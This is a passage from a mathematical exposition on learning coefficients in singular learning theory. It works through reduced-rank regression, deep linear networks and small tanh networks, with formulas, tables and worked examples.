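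| Rank k of W₁ | Conditions on W₁ | Conditions on W₂ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 |

The minimum is 3, so λ = 3/2. When k = 0 or k = 2, one of the matrices must be zero. When k = 1, both can be nonzero. For example, the network outputs zero if W₁ copies the first input to the first hidden unit and sets the second hidden unit to zero, while W₂ uses only the second hidden unit.

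A direct estimate of the volume confirms the value. Let t be the tolerance on the entries of W₂W₁, so that t is about √δ. Every 2×2 matrix W₁ stretches one direction by some factor s₁ and the perpendicular direction by a factor s₂ no larger than s₁. If both factors are of order one, all four entries of W₂ must be of order t, which has probability proportional to t⁴. If both factors are below t, W₂ is unconstrained but all four entries of W₁ must be small, so the probability is again proportional to t⁴. If s₁ is of order one, s₂ is below t with probability proportional to t, and each of the two rows of W₂ must then satisfy one condition, also with probability proportional to t, which gives t³ in total. Intermediate values of s₂ contribute the integral of t⁴/s₂² from t to 1, which is also about t³. V(δ) therefore shrinks like t³ = δ^(3/2) with no logarithmic factor, so m = 1. Most of the low-loss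 volume lies near pairs in which both matrices have rank one.

When the true function is zero, the learning coefficient is 2 for the one-matrix model and 3/2 for the two-layer model. The two-layer model therefore assigns the data a higher probability, by a factor that grows like √n, which is 1,000 at a million data points.

The local coefficient varies among perfect fits. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi sort the pairs with W₂W₁ = 0 into six types, which for these widths correspond to the possible ranks of W₁ and W₂: (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 2). If W₁ has rank 2, it keeps rank 2 under small changes, so all four entries of W₂ must be zero and the local coefficient is 2. The same holds with the matrices exchanged. At the other four types the local coefficient is 3/2, because every neighbourhood of such a pair contains pairs of type (1, 1), and no perfect fit has a local coefficient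 below the global one.

This includes the point where all eight weights are zero, although K grows only like the fourth power of the weights there. As with w₁w₂, this flatness does not lower the coefficient, because shrinking all eight weights together gives the candidate value 8/4 = 2, which is larger than 3/2.

### The formula for every width and rank

In *Stochastic Complexities of Reduced Rank Regression in Bayesian Estimation*, Aoyagi and Watanabe (2005) found λ and m for every case of the two-matrix model. Both depend on the true map only through its rank r. Liu and Suzuki (2024) give the result in *Learning under Singularity* as a table of cases, which can be written as follows.

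| Case | λ | m |
|---|---|---|
| M + r > N + H | (HN − Hr + Mr)/2 | 1 |
| N + r > M + H | (HM − Hr + Nr)/2 | 1 |
| H + r > M + N | MN/2 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + N + H + r is even | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 | 1 |
| None of these, and M + N + H + r is odd | MN/2 − (M + N − H − r)²/8 + 1/8 | 2 |

For r = 0, every row follows from the count. Completing the square gives

(M − k)(H − k) + Nk = MH − (M + H − N)²/4 + (k − (M + H − N)/2)²

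The last term is smallest when k is as close as possible to (M + H − N)/2. If this is a whole number in the allowed range, the last term vanishes and λ = MH/2 − (M + H − N)²/8. Multiplied out, this is

λ = (2MN + 2MH + 2NH − M² − N² − H²)/8

and the formula in the table gives the same expression. For M = N = H = 2 it is 12/8 = 3/2.

If M + H − N is odd, the best k lies halfway between two whole numbers. Rounding k by 1/2 in either direction adds 1/4 to the count and 1/8 to λ, which explains the parity term. The two rounded values give two families of perfect fits with the same codimension. These families cross, and the volume near the crossing has an extra logarithm, as it did for the lines a = 0 and b = 0 in the loss a²b², so m = 2.

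In the other rows, the best k falls outside the allowed range. If N exceeds M + H, the best k is negative, so the nearest allowed value is k = 0 and λ = MH/2. If M exceeds N + H, the nearest allowed value is k = H, so λ = NH/2. If H exceeds M + N, the nearest allowed value is k = M, so λ = MN/2, the same as for one matrix.

The multiplied-out expression is symmetric in the three widths, so for the zero map λ doesn't depend on which layer is the narrow one. For example, λ is 2 both for a network with 4 inputs, 1 hidden unit and 4 outputs and for one with 1 input, 4 hidden units and 4 outputs, although the two networks compute different sets of functions.

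Non-negative matrix factorization also writes a matrix as a product but allows no negative entries. *Singularities of Non-negative Matrix Factorization and their application to Bayesian inference* (2026) derives local coefficients for it that have the same structure. Each is 4MN minus a square, divided by 8, plus 1/8 if a parity condition holds.

### Why higher rank costs more

Now let the true map have rank r. Changing the input and output coordinates does not change λ, so we can choose them so that B₀ has an r×r identity block in the top left corner and zeros elsewhere. The first r rows and the first r columns together contain r(M + N − r) entries. Near any perfect fit, small changes in the weights move all of these entries independently and to first order, so each entry contributes 1/2 to λ, just as it would in a single matrix.

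Carrying r directions through the network occupies r of the H hidden dimensions. After a change of variables, what remains of the loss is that of a zero map from M − r inputs to N − r outputs through H − r hidden units. So

λ(rank r) = r(M + N − r)/2 + λ(zero map with widths M − r, H − r, N − r)

*Singular Geometry of Low-Rank Adaptation* (2026) uses the same split. Low-rank adaptation fine-tunes a large network by adding a product of two thin matrices to one of its weight matrices, and this product is a reduced-rank model.

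Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian Information Criterion for Singular Models*, give the values for 3 inputs and 5 outputs, and these agree with the formula:

| Hidden width H | r = 0 | r = 1 | r = 2 | r = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/2 | 7/2 | | |
| 2 | 3 | 9/2 | 6 | |
| 3 | 9/2 | 11/2 | 13/2 | 15/2 |

For H = 3 and r = 1, the occupied row and column contain 1·(3 + 5 − 1) = 7 entries and contribute 7/2. The remainder is a zero map with 2 inputs, 2 hidden units and 4 outputs. Its counts are 4 for k = 0, 5 for k = 1 and 8 for k = 2, so it contributes half the smallest, which is 2, and the total is 11/2. A single matrix has λ = 15/2 at all four ranks, so the second layer lowers λ by 3 at the zero map, 2 at rank one and 1 at rank two, and leaves it unchanged at rank three.

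The learning coefficient λ rises with the true rank r because the second layer lowers λ only through the part of the map that is zero. Entries there can vanish in several ways, with W₁ and W₂ sharing the conditions, but a nonzero entry must have one particular value, and every error in it counts in full. Each additional direction in the true map moves more entries out of the zero block and leaves one fewer hidden unit for it. Drton and Plummer use this dependence of λ on the true rank to build a criterion for choosing the rank from data.

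At full rank the discounted block is empty. If M ≤ N and r = M, the formula gives λ = M(M + N − M)/2 = MN/2 for any hidden width that can express the map. W₁ must have rank M to keep all M input directions distinct, so changes to W₂ alone can move the product in all MN directions. If N < M and r = N, the same argument works with the two matrices exchanged. Graziani's full-rank condition therefore holds at every perfect fit.

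Liu and Suzuki's example has M = 3, N = 4, H = 3 and r = 3. The network has 21 weights, but λ is 6, the same as for a single 3×4 matrix. Kurumadani checks a smaller case directly, with one input, two hidden units, two outputs and a nonzero true map. He finds that, near every perfect fit, two of the six coordinates determine the error, each with a first-order effect, so K behaves like a sum of two squares and λ = 1. This is again MN/2, since a nonzero map from a single input always has full rank.

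When a map is one rank short of full, a second linear layer may leave λ unchanged and add only a logarithmic factor. For M = N = H = 4 and r = 3, the occupied rows and columns contribute 3·5/2 = 15/2 to λ. The remainder is a single number written as a product of two weights, which has λ = 1/2 and m = 2. The total is therefore λ = 8 with m = 2, while a single matrix has λ = 8 with m = 1.

The split also gives local coefficients. *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models* (2026) lists them as 7, 21/2 and 7 for three weight settings that compute the same rank-one map in a network with layers of 3, 2 and 10 units. The map occupies 1·(3 + 10 − 1) = 12 entries and contributes 6 to each coefficient. One hidden unit is left over. After the change of variables, it has two weights, a, on the side with 3 units and nine weights, b, on the side with 10, and the remaining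 loss is |a|²·|b|².

- Where a is zero and b is not, the loss grows like |a|², which adds 2/2 = 1 and gives 7.
- Where b is zero and a is not, it grows like |b|², which adds 9/2 and gives 21/2.
- Where both are zero, the smaller of the two values applies, and the result is again 7.

At the last kind of point, second derivatives account for only part of the coefficient. The remaining loss is of fourth order there, so the matrix of second derivatives of K has rank 12, while 2λ is 14. The paper also finds a gap between the rank of this matrix and 2λ at one of the three settings in its numerical comparison, and attributes it to terms of order higher than two.

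### Widening the hidden layer

Suppose the true map is the zero map with 4 inputs and 4 outputs. One matrix gives λ = 8 and m = 1. With two matrices, the count is (4 − k)(H − k) + 4k, and the table below shows the effect of the hidden width H. The last column refers to the set of maps the network can compute, which is the set of 4×4 matrices of rank at most H.

| H | Best rank k of W₁ | Conditions | λ | m | Half the dimension of the set of maps |
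|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 7 | 3.5 | 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 or 2 | 10 | 5 | 2 | 7.5 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 1 | 8 |
| 5 | 2 or 3 | 14 | 7 | 2 | 8 |
| 6 | 3 | 15 | 7.5 | 1 | 8 |
| 7 | 3 or 4 | 16 | 8 | 2 | 8 |
| 8 | 4 | 16 | 8 | 1 | 8 |

For H below 4, the two-layer network cannot compute every linear map, so it differs from the one-matrix network in both its functions and its parametrization. To separate the two effects, we can use a prior spread evenly over the maps of rank at most H, in proportion to surface area in the space of 4×4 matrices. Multiplying a map by a number does not raise its rank, so these maps form a cone, which has dimension D = H(8 − H). The part of the cone within distance t of zero has an area proportional to t^D, so this prior gives λ = D/2, the value in the last column.

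At H = 1, restricting the functions lowers λ from 8 to 3.5, and writing them as products lowers it to 2. At H = 2, the same two steps lower λ from 8 to 6 and then to 3.5. At H = 3, the restriction accounts for only 0.5 of the total drop of 3.

From H = 4 on, the network can compute all 4×4 matrices, so the set of functions no longer changes and any difference between the learning coefficient and 8 comes from the parametrization alone. The coefficient is 6 at H = 4, 7 at H = 5, 7.5 at H = 6, and 8 for every H from 7 on. From H = 4 to H = 8, the number of weights doubles from 32 to 64, and the classical value rises from 16 to 32.

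Widening removes the advantage because low rank imposes more conditions on W₁ as H grows. When H is at least M, lowering the rank of W₁ from M to M − 1 imposes H − M + 1 conditions on W₁ and removes N conditions from W₂, so it reduces the total only if H is less than M + N − 1. At H = M + N − 1, which is 7 in the example, the two ranks tie and produce an extra logarithm. In wider networks the largest family of perfect fits has W₁ at full rank, and both λ and m are the same as for one matrix.

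The prior that the weights induce on functions changes along with the coefficient. With one input, one output and H = 1, the slope c is w₁w₂, and its density is infinite at zero. With H = 2, the slope is the sum of two such products. Under standard normal priors, its density is ½·e^(−|c|), which is finite at zero, as is the density of a slope stored in one weight.

True maps of higher rank follow the same pattern, but the advantage disappears at a smaller width. *Equations of States in Singular Statistical Estimation* (2007) simulates networks with 6 inputs, 6 outputs and hidden widths from 1 to 6, where the true map has rank 3. The formula does not apply to widths 1 and 2, which cannot express the true map. For widths 3 to 6 it gives λ = 13.5, 15, 16 and 17, and λ reaches the one-matrix value of 18 at width 8. With the simulation's 500 data points, the predicted extra loss λ/n rises from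 0.027 at width 3 to 0.034 at width 6, compared with 0.036 for one matrix.

Depth and width therefore have opposite effects on λ, unless the true map has full rank, in which case neither changes it. For a true map of lower rank r, a second layer lowers λ exactly when H is less than M + N − r − 1. Each added hidden unit then raises λ back toward its one-layer value, which it reaches at H = M + N − r − 1.

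## What do further linear layers do?

A deep linear network multiplies L weight matrices, so it computes y = W_L·…·W₂W₁x. Its L + 1 widths are the input width H₀, the output width H_L and the L − 1 hidden widths. If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the network can compute every linear map at any depth, so changing L changes only the parametrization. The previous section treated L = 2, where the second matrix lowers λ for maps of low rank. Further matrices lower λ by smaller and smaller amounts until it stops falling.

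### Aoyagi's formula

Aoyagi restates her 2024 formula, which gives λ and m for any depth, any widths and any rank r of the true map.

1. Subtract r from every width and sort the results so that d₀ ≤ d₁ ≤ … ≤ d_L. If d₀ = 0, then λ = r(H₀ + H_L − r)/2 and m = 1, and nothing more is needed.
2. Find the largest ℓ for which d₀ + d₁ + … + d_ℓ is at least ℓ·d_ℓ. Call this sum S.
3. Divide S by ℓ and let a be the remainder, with a = ℓ if the division is exact.

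Then

λ = r(H₀ + H_L − r)/2 + S²/(4ℓ) − (d₀² + … + d_ℓ²)/4 + a(ℓ − a)/(4ℓ)

m = a(ℓ − a) + 1

As with two layers, the first term comes from the rank of the true map, and the other terms come from the zero map that remains. The last term is a rounding correction, which is positive only when ℓ does not divide S. For two matrices, this correction is 0 or 1/8 and is the parity term of the two-layer formula.

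Take the zero map in a network of five matrices with widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13. The four smallest widths add up to 31, which is more than 3·9 = 27. The five smallest add up to 43, which is less than 4·12 = 48. So ℓ = 3 and S = 31, and dividing 31 by 3 leaves a = 1. The formula gives

λ = 961/12 − (49 + 49 + 64 + 81)/4 + 2/12 = 19.5

with m = 1·2 + 1 = 3. The widths 12 and 13 do not appear in the calculation, and replacing them with 1,200 and 1,300 would leave the result unchanged. Only the narrower layers matter.

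### Counting broken chains

Aoyagi's formula does not make it obvious why λ takes these values. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi found that it reduces to half the codimension of the set of perfect fits, the same rule that the previous section used for two matrices. Their calculation of the codimension also shows why depth lowers λ.

Suppose the true map is zero. Changing the basis of the input space, the output space or any hidden space does not affect whether the product of the matrices is zero, so we can group weight settings that differ only by such changes into classes. Gabriel's theorem on diagrams of vector spaces and linear maps implies that there are finitely many classes. Each class contains a setting in which every matrix consists of zeros and ones, with at most one 1 in each row and column. In that setting, each unit connects to at most one unit in each adjacent layer, so the network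 is a collection of separate chains. It computes the zero map exactly when no chain runs from the input to the output.

Now let all the widths equal h. In the largest classes of perfect fits, there are h chains and each breaks at exactly one matrix. If a chain broke twice, mending one of the breaks would give a larger class that still computes zero. A broken chain has a front piece, which starts at the input, and a back piece, which ends at the output. The output stops being zero, to first order, when a small change in a weight joins some front piece to some back piece. The codimension is the number of such pairs that a single weight can join:

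- The two pieces of the same chain can always be joined, which gives h conditions.
- If two chains break at the same matrix, each front piece can be joined to the other chain's back piece, which gives 2 conditions.
- If two chains break at different matrices, only the front piece of the chain that breaks later reaches far enough to join the other chain's back piece, which gives 1 condition.

The total is h(h + 1)/2 plus the number of pairs of chains that break at the same matrix. If e_i chains break at matrix i, there are e₁(e₁ − 1)/2 + … + e_L(e_L − 1)/2 such pairs. Since the e_i add up to h, half the total is

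λ = (h² + e₁² + … + e_L²)/4

The codimension is the smallest possible count, so we choose the whole numbers e_i as equal as possible.

The case of two 2×2 matrices shows that these conditions act on the loss to first order. Let the first chain break at W₁ and the second at W₂. Near this setting, W₁ has rows (a, b) and (c, 1 + d), and W₂ has rows (1 + p, q) and (u, v), with all letters small. To first order, the entries of W₂W₁ are a in the top left, b + q in the top right and v in the bottom right. The bottom left entry is ua + vc, which has no first-order part and vanishes whenever the other three entries do. K therefore behaves like a² + (b + q)² + v², and the local coefficient is 3/2. We count pairs of pieces rather than weights because two different weights, such as b and q, can make the same join but together face only one condition.

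This argument works for any number of layers. At a typical point of the largest class, the loss is a sum of squares, one for each condition, so λ is at most half the codimension. The argument does not rule out a smaller coefficient at a more degenerate perfect fit. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi rule this out by showing that their codimension formula agrees with Aoyagi's formula for λ, so their proof that λ equals half the codimension depends on her calculation. They call deep linear networks "mildly singular". In networks that reuse one weight, by contrast, λ falls further below half the codimension with every reuse.

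Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi expect the same equality to hold for local coefficients, but they leave this for future work.

### Unequal widths and the order of the layers

When the layers have different widths, the wider ones contain extra units. Suppose first that the widths increase from input to output, d₀ ≤ d₁ ≤ … ≤ d_L. The extra units in each layer start new chains that run to the output, and a front piece can join any of these that start early enough. A chain that breaks at matrix i can reach d_i − d₀ of them. The count becomes

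codimension = (d₀² + e₁² + … + e_L²)/2 + e₁(d₁ − d₀) + … + e_L(d_L − d₀)

and we minimize it over whole numbers e_i ≥ 0 that add up to d₀.

We can easily do this by hand by placing the d₀ breaks one at a time, always at the i where e_i + d_i is currently smallest. For the widths 7, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 13, this puts three breaks at the first matrix, two at the second and one at the third, after which all three places are tied for the last break. The three best choices are therefore (4, 2, 1, 0, 0), (3, 3, 1, 0, 0) and (3, 2, 2, 0, 0), and each gives a codimension of 39. Half of this is 19.5, as before. No breaks go at the layers with 12 and 13 units because breaking a chain there would add too many conditions.

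The same calculation works when the widths are not in increasing order, because the codimension doesn't depend on their order at any depth. Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi call this result surprising. For example, with two matrices and the zero map, the widths 2, 3, 2 give 12 weights and two families of perfect fits, while the widths 2, 2, 3 give 10 weights and three families. The codimension is 4 in both cases, so λ = 2.

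Their proof uses a power series in a variable q. Write P_s for 1/((1 − q)(1 − q²)…(1 − q^s)), with P₀ = 1. They show that the series

P_{d₀}·…·P_{d_L} − P₁·P_{d₀−1}·…·P_{d_L−1} + q·P₂·P_{d₀−2}·…·P_{d_L−2} − …

starts with the term θ·q^C, where C is the codimension and θ is the number of families that attain it. The sum stops when the smallest width reaches zero. Each term contains the widths only as a product, so rearranging them changes nothing. For a product of two single weights, the widths are 1, 1, 1 and the series is 1/(1 − q)³ − 1/(1 − q) = 2q + …, which gives two families of codimension 1. These are the lines w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 0. The series comes from a calculation in equivariant cohomology, a branch of topology, and Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi know of no proof that uses only elementary algebra.

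For a true map of rank r, the order of the hidden widths still doesn't matter, but λ also depends on the input and output widths through the term r(H₀ + H_L − r)/2. For example, a rank-one map has λ = 2 in the network with widths 2, 3, 2 and λ = 5/2 in the one with widths 2, 2, 3.

### A floor for equal widths

With one matrix, all h chains have to break in the same place, so e₁ = h and λ = h²/2. With two matrices, the breaks can be divided between them, and λ drops to about 3h²/8. More matrices allow the breaks to spread further until there is at most one per matrix, which happens at L = h. From then on the sum of the squares is h, and

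λ = h(h + 1)/4

at every greater depth. Two chains that break at different matrices still cost one condition between them, so adding places to break cannot bring the count below h(h + 1)/2.

For wide layers, λ at depth L is approximately h²(L + 1)/(4L), so adding matrices can nearly halve the one-matrix value but not reduce it further. Two matrices give half of this reduction and three give two thirds. With layers of 100 units, λ is 5,000 for one matrix, 3,750 for two, 3,333.5 for three, 2,750 for ten and 2,525 for 100 or more. The number of weights grows from 10,000 with one matrix to a million with 100.

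The floor applies to the global coefficient, which is the smallest local coefficient among the perfect fits. If the first of four 4×4 matrices is zero and the other three are invertible, all four chains break at the first matrix. Small changes in W₁ then change all 16 entries of the product, so the local coefficient is 8, as it is for a single matrix.

### Rank and depth together

A true map of rank r has r chains that run from input to output without a break. This leaves a zero map of width h − r, so for equal widths

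λ = r(2h − r)/2 + ((h − r)² + e₁² + … + e_L²)/4

where the e_i are now as equal as possible with sum h − r. For networks with 4 units in every layer, this gives the following values of λ:

| Rank of the true map | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 |
| 1 | 8 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 2 | 8 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

For example, the first term for a rank-one map with three matrices is 1·(8 − 1)/2 = 3.5. The remaining three chains break at three different matrices, which adds (9 + 3)/4 = 3, for a total of 6.5.

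A single matrix has the same learning coefficient for every 4×4 map, while the deeper networks have a lower one for maps of low rank, as the previous section showed for two matrices. The reduction comes from pairs of broken chains, so it occurs only when the map's rank is at least two below full. Once L reaches h − r, the reduction is (h − r)(h − r − 1)/4, which here is 3, 1.5 and 0.5 for ranks 0, 1 and 2.

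Under the prior, the share of weight settings whose map lies within t of zero shrinks like t^(2λ). Halving t divides this share by 2¹⁶ = 65,536 with one matrix, by 4,096 with two, and by 1,024 with four. When the zero map generates the data, the four-matrix network therefore gives the data a higher probability than the one-matrix network does, by a factor that grows like n³. If the true map has rank 4, the factor stays bounded.

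### What happens to the multiplicity

After λ reaches its floor, m can keep growing. For equal widths, Aoyagi's formula becomes m = a(L − a) + 1, where a is the remainder when h − r is divided by L. Once L exceeds h − r, the remainder is h − r itself, so each additional matrix raises m by h − r. These are the multiplicities for the networks in the previous table:

| Rank of the true map | L = 1 | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 | L = 6 |
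|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 9 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The rank 2 row also applies to the zero map in networks of width 2, where λ is 3/2 from L = 2 on, but m is 1, 1, 3 and 5 for L = 1, 2, 3 and 4. The rank 3 row is the scalar product w₁·…·w_L again, because only one chain of weights is left whose product must be zero.

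A larger m lowers the free energy by (m − 1)·log log n. At realistic n, this term can overstate the benefit of depth because it leaves out constants that shrink as L grows. Suppose the true slope is zero, and one model stores the slope as a product of five weights while another stores it in a single weight. At a million data points, the term gives the product an advantage of 4·log log n, or about 10.5. That much data determines the slope to within about 0.001, and the product puts about 182 times as much prior probability in that range as the single weight does. The logarithm of 182 is 5.2, about half of the predicted advantage.

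The two main sources use θ for different numbers. In Aoyagi's paper, θ is the multiplicity m. In the paper by Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi, it is the number of families of perfect fits that have the smallest codimension. Both numbers are L for a product of L single weights, but in general they differ. There are "ℓ choose a" families, one for each choice of which matrices get the extra breaks, while m is a(ℓ − a) + 1. With four 2×2 matrices and the zero map, two of the four matrices each break one chain, so there are six families, but m = 5. Shirodkar describes m as the number of components that attain the smallest λ, which would give 6 here. The formula for the multiplicity that Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi print lacks the final + 1, so it would give a single matrix a multiplicity of 0, but a multiplicity is at least 1.

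### Does λ fall with depth?

Aoyagi concludes that the learning coefficient decreases as the number of layers increases, and she gives this as one theoretical reason why deep linear networks are effective. But in the table of ranks, adding layers does not change λ when the true map has full rank or one less, and for lower ranks λ stops decreasing after a few layers.

A weaker statement is true in general. If the inputs, the outputs and the true map stay fixed, inserting a hidden layer cannot raise λ, provided the layer is wide enough for the network to still express the map. Suppose first that the true map is zero and the new matrix comes after all the others. Any weights for which the old matrices already multiply to zero remain perfect fits, whatever the new matrix is, so the set of perfect fits has codimension no larger than before. Since the order of the widths does not matter, the same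 holds for a layer inserted anywhere. For a map of rank r, the same argument applies to the widths reduced by r, and the term r(H₀ + H_L − r)/2 does not change.

How much λ falls depends on the width of the new layers. These are the values of λ for the zero map with 4 inputs and 4 outputs, where every hidden layer has H units:

| H | L = 2 | L = 3 | L = 4 | L = 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
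| 2 | 3.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 5.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7 | 6.5 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| 6 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 7 or more | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 |

All the networks in a row compute the same set of maps, those of rank at most H, so any change along a row comes from the parametrization alone. With 7 or more hidden units, a network of any depth has the same λ as a single matrix. Breaking a chain at a wide layer requires so many conditions that the best choice puts all four breaks in the same place. With narrow hidden layers, depth has a large effect. At H = 1 and L = 3, the middle weight is a single number, and setting it to zero makes the whole map zero, so λ = 1/2.

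The table also shows that narrowing the hidden layers usually changes λ more than adding layers does. This matters for a plot that Lau and colleagues use to show that λ decreases with depth even though the number of weights grows. They calibrate their sampling method against Aoyagi's formula, and calculate λ for many linear networks with 2 to 800 hidden layers. They choose each width at random between 100 and 2,000, and the rank of the true map at random between zero and the narrowest width.

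In this design, deeper networks also tend to have narrower bottlenecks. The narrowest width averages about 575 among three random widths and about 102 among 801. Since the rank cannot exceed the narrowest width, the average rank also falls, from about 290 to about 51. The networks in the plot therefore differ in depth, bottleneck width and the true map they have to learn.

To separate these effects, we can fix a true map of rank 50 with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs and apply the formula to several networks:

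| Network | λ, rounded |
|---|---|
| One matrix | 500,000 |
| Two matrices, hidden width 1,000 | 387,000 |
| 950 or more matrices, all hidden widths 1,000 | 275,000 |
| Two matrices, hidden width 100 | 72,200 |
| 50 or more matrices, one hidden width 100 and the others 1,000 | 71,900 |

In all five networks, the rank contributes 50·1,950/2 = 48,750 to λ. Without a bottleneck, going from two matrices to 950 lowers λ by about 29%. Narrowing the single hidden layer from 1,000 to 100 units lowers it by about 81%. With this bottleneck, adding 48 or more layers of 1,000 units lowers λ by only 300, or less than half a percent.

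## How does the coefficient change in small tanh networks?

Extra linear layers change how a network stores a map, but the map stays linear. An activation function between the layers changes the set of functions as well. The smallest tanh network that shows what this does to λ has one input, one output and H hidden units:

f(x) = a₁·tanh(b₁x) + … + a_H·tanh(b_Hx)

The tanh network has H input weights b, H output weights a, and no biases. Without the tanh, it would be the two-matrix linear network with one input and one output, which computes the line (a₁b₁ + … + a_Hb_H)·x. The zero function is the only function both networks can compute, so the comparison starts there.

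### The zero function

The power series of tanh contains only odd powers: tanh(z) = z − z³/3 + 2z⁵/15 − …. Substituting it into f gives

f(x) = (Σ a_h·b_h)·x − ⅓·(Σ a_h·b_h³)·x³ + (2/15)·(Σ a_h·b_h⁵)·x⁵ − …

The tanh network computes zero if and only if all these sums are zero. The linear network needs only the first sum, Σ a_h·b_h, to be zero, so its loss is at most a constant multiple of the tanh network's loss near b = 0. By the comparison principle, the tanh network's λ is at least as large as the linear network's.

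The list of conditions is infinite, but the first H imply the rest. For two units, write p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the sums with powers 1, 3 and 5. Then

p₃ = (b₁² + b₂²)·p₂ − b₁²b₂²·p₁

so p₃ is small whenever p₁ and p₂ are small. A similar identity exists for every H, because b₁², …, b_H² are the roots of a polynomial of degree H. Washino and Takahashi, in *On the Proof of Lemmata in the Statistical Model*, use this reduction to finitely many polynomials to describe the perfect fits of a network with two hidden units. For small input weights, K is therefore within constant factors of p₁² + … + p_H².

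To estimate the volume of low-loss weights, let ε ≈ √δ be the tolerance on each sum. For a whole number i, we consider input weights no larger than β = ε^(1/(2i+1)).

1. The H input weights all lie in this range with probability proportional to β^H.
2. Every sum with power 2i + 1 or higher is then of order ε at most, because β^(2i+1) = ε. These conditions cost nothing more.
3. The sums with powers 1, 3, …, 2i − 1 remain. Write b_h = β·c_h, with c_h of order one. The sum with power 2j − 1 is β^(2j−1)·Σ a_h·c_h^(2j−1), so it stays below ε if Σ a_h·c_h^(2j−1) is below β^(2i+2−2j). This is one condition on the output weights.
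4. For j = 1, …, i, these conditions have probabilities proportional to β^(2i), β^(2i−2), …, β². Their product is β^(i²+i).

Altogether the volume is at least of order β^(H+i²+i) = ε^((H+i²+i)/(2i+1)). Since ε is √δ, this gives

λ ≤ (H + i² + i)/(4i + 2)

Going from i − 1 to i lowers this value if i² < H, leaves it unchanged if i² = H, and raises it if i² > H. The largest i with i² ≤ H therefore minimizes it.

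This is only an upper bound, since the estimate covers one region of weights and others could hold more volume. For two units, a direct estimate rules that out. Let b₁ be the input weight with the larger absolute value, and let β = |b₁|. The first sum confines a₁ to an interval of width about ε/β. Subtracting b₁²·p₁ from p₂ leaves a₂b₂(b₂² − b₁²), which must also be at most of order ε. If β is below ε^(1/3), this holds automatically, and integrating β·(ε/β) over β gives a volume of order ε^(4/3). If β is larger, the contribution at β is about ε²/β³, apart from a logarithm of β³/ε, and integrating from ε^(1/3) to 1 again gives ε^(4/3). So λ = 2/3, as the formula gives for H = 2.

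For any number of hidden units, Aoyagi and Watanabe, in *Resolution of Singularities and the Generalization Error with Bayesian Estimation* (2005), determined the coefficient by resolving the singularity. Aoyagi (2019), in *Learning Coefficient of Vandermonde Matrix-Type Singularities in Model Selection*, gives the exact formula for one input and M outputs. For tanh it reads

λ = (H + M(i² + i))/(4i + 2)

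where i is the largest whole number with M·i² ≤ H. The multiplicity is 2 if M·i² = H, and 1 otherwise. With M = 1 this is the value that the scaling argument gives, so the upper bound is exact.

| Hidden units H | Weights | λ, linear | λ, tanh | m, tanh | λ, activation eˣ − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1 | 3/4 |
| 3 | 6 | 1/2 | 5/6 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 8 | 1/2 | 1 | 2 | 7/6 |
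| 9 | 18 | 1/2 | 3/2 | 2 | 15/8 |

The linear network has λ = 1/2 at any width, as the two-matrix formula gives. In the tanh network, λ rises with each added unit, but by smaller amounts as the network grows. At 100 units it is 5, compared with a classical value of 100. If the zero function generates n = 1,000,000 data points, the two-unit tanh network gives them a probability lower than the two-unit linear network does, by a factor of about n^(1/6) = 10.

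### Conditions with prices

Kurumadani (2026), in *Upper Bounds for Local Learning Coefficients of Three-Layer Neural Networks*, reduces this kind of calculation to a counting rule. Starting with the condition that has the lowest power of b, we count conditions until their powers add up to H, the number of input weights. If the last condition would take the total past H, we count only the fraction of it that fits. The resulting count is 2λ.

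The Taylor series of tanh has terms of degree 1, 3, 5 and so on, and the first i degrees add up to 1 + 3 + … + (2i − 1) = i². With H hidden units, 2λ is the number of terms whose degrees fit within a total of H, including a fraction of the next term. The number of whole terms is therefore the largest i with i² ≤ H, and the remaining H − i² adds (H − i²)/(2i + 1). For H = 3, this gives 2λ = 1 + 2/3 = 5/3. The linear network has only a term of degree 1, so 2λ stays at 1 as H grows. Graziani's network, with the activation xʳ, has only a term of degree r and one hidden unit, so 2λ = 1/r.

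The last column of the table is for an activation whose series contains every power (1, 2, 3, …). More conditions then fit under the same limit on the power, so λ is higher than for tanh. Aoyagi's one-input formula covers any activation whose powers are evenly spaced, including this one. The swish function x/(1 + e⁻ˣ) has the powers 1, 2, 4, 6, …, which are not evenly spaced. For swish, Kurumadani's rule gives an upper bound, for example λ ≤ 9/8 for four units, but his argument does not prove that the bound is exact.

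In deep linear networks, λ was half the codimension of the set of perfect fits, but this does not hold for tanh networks. In any family of perfect fits to the zero function, a unit with b = 0 satisfies one condition. A group of s units whose input weights share the same nonzero size satisfies s − 1 conditions to make those sizes equal and one more to make the output weights cancel. Every family therefore has codimension H, which gives a bound of H/2. At H = 2 the bound is 1, while λ is 2/3. The extra volume of near-perfect fits lies where all the input weights are small and the families meet.

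### A network that has to compute tanh(x)

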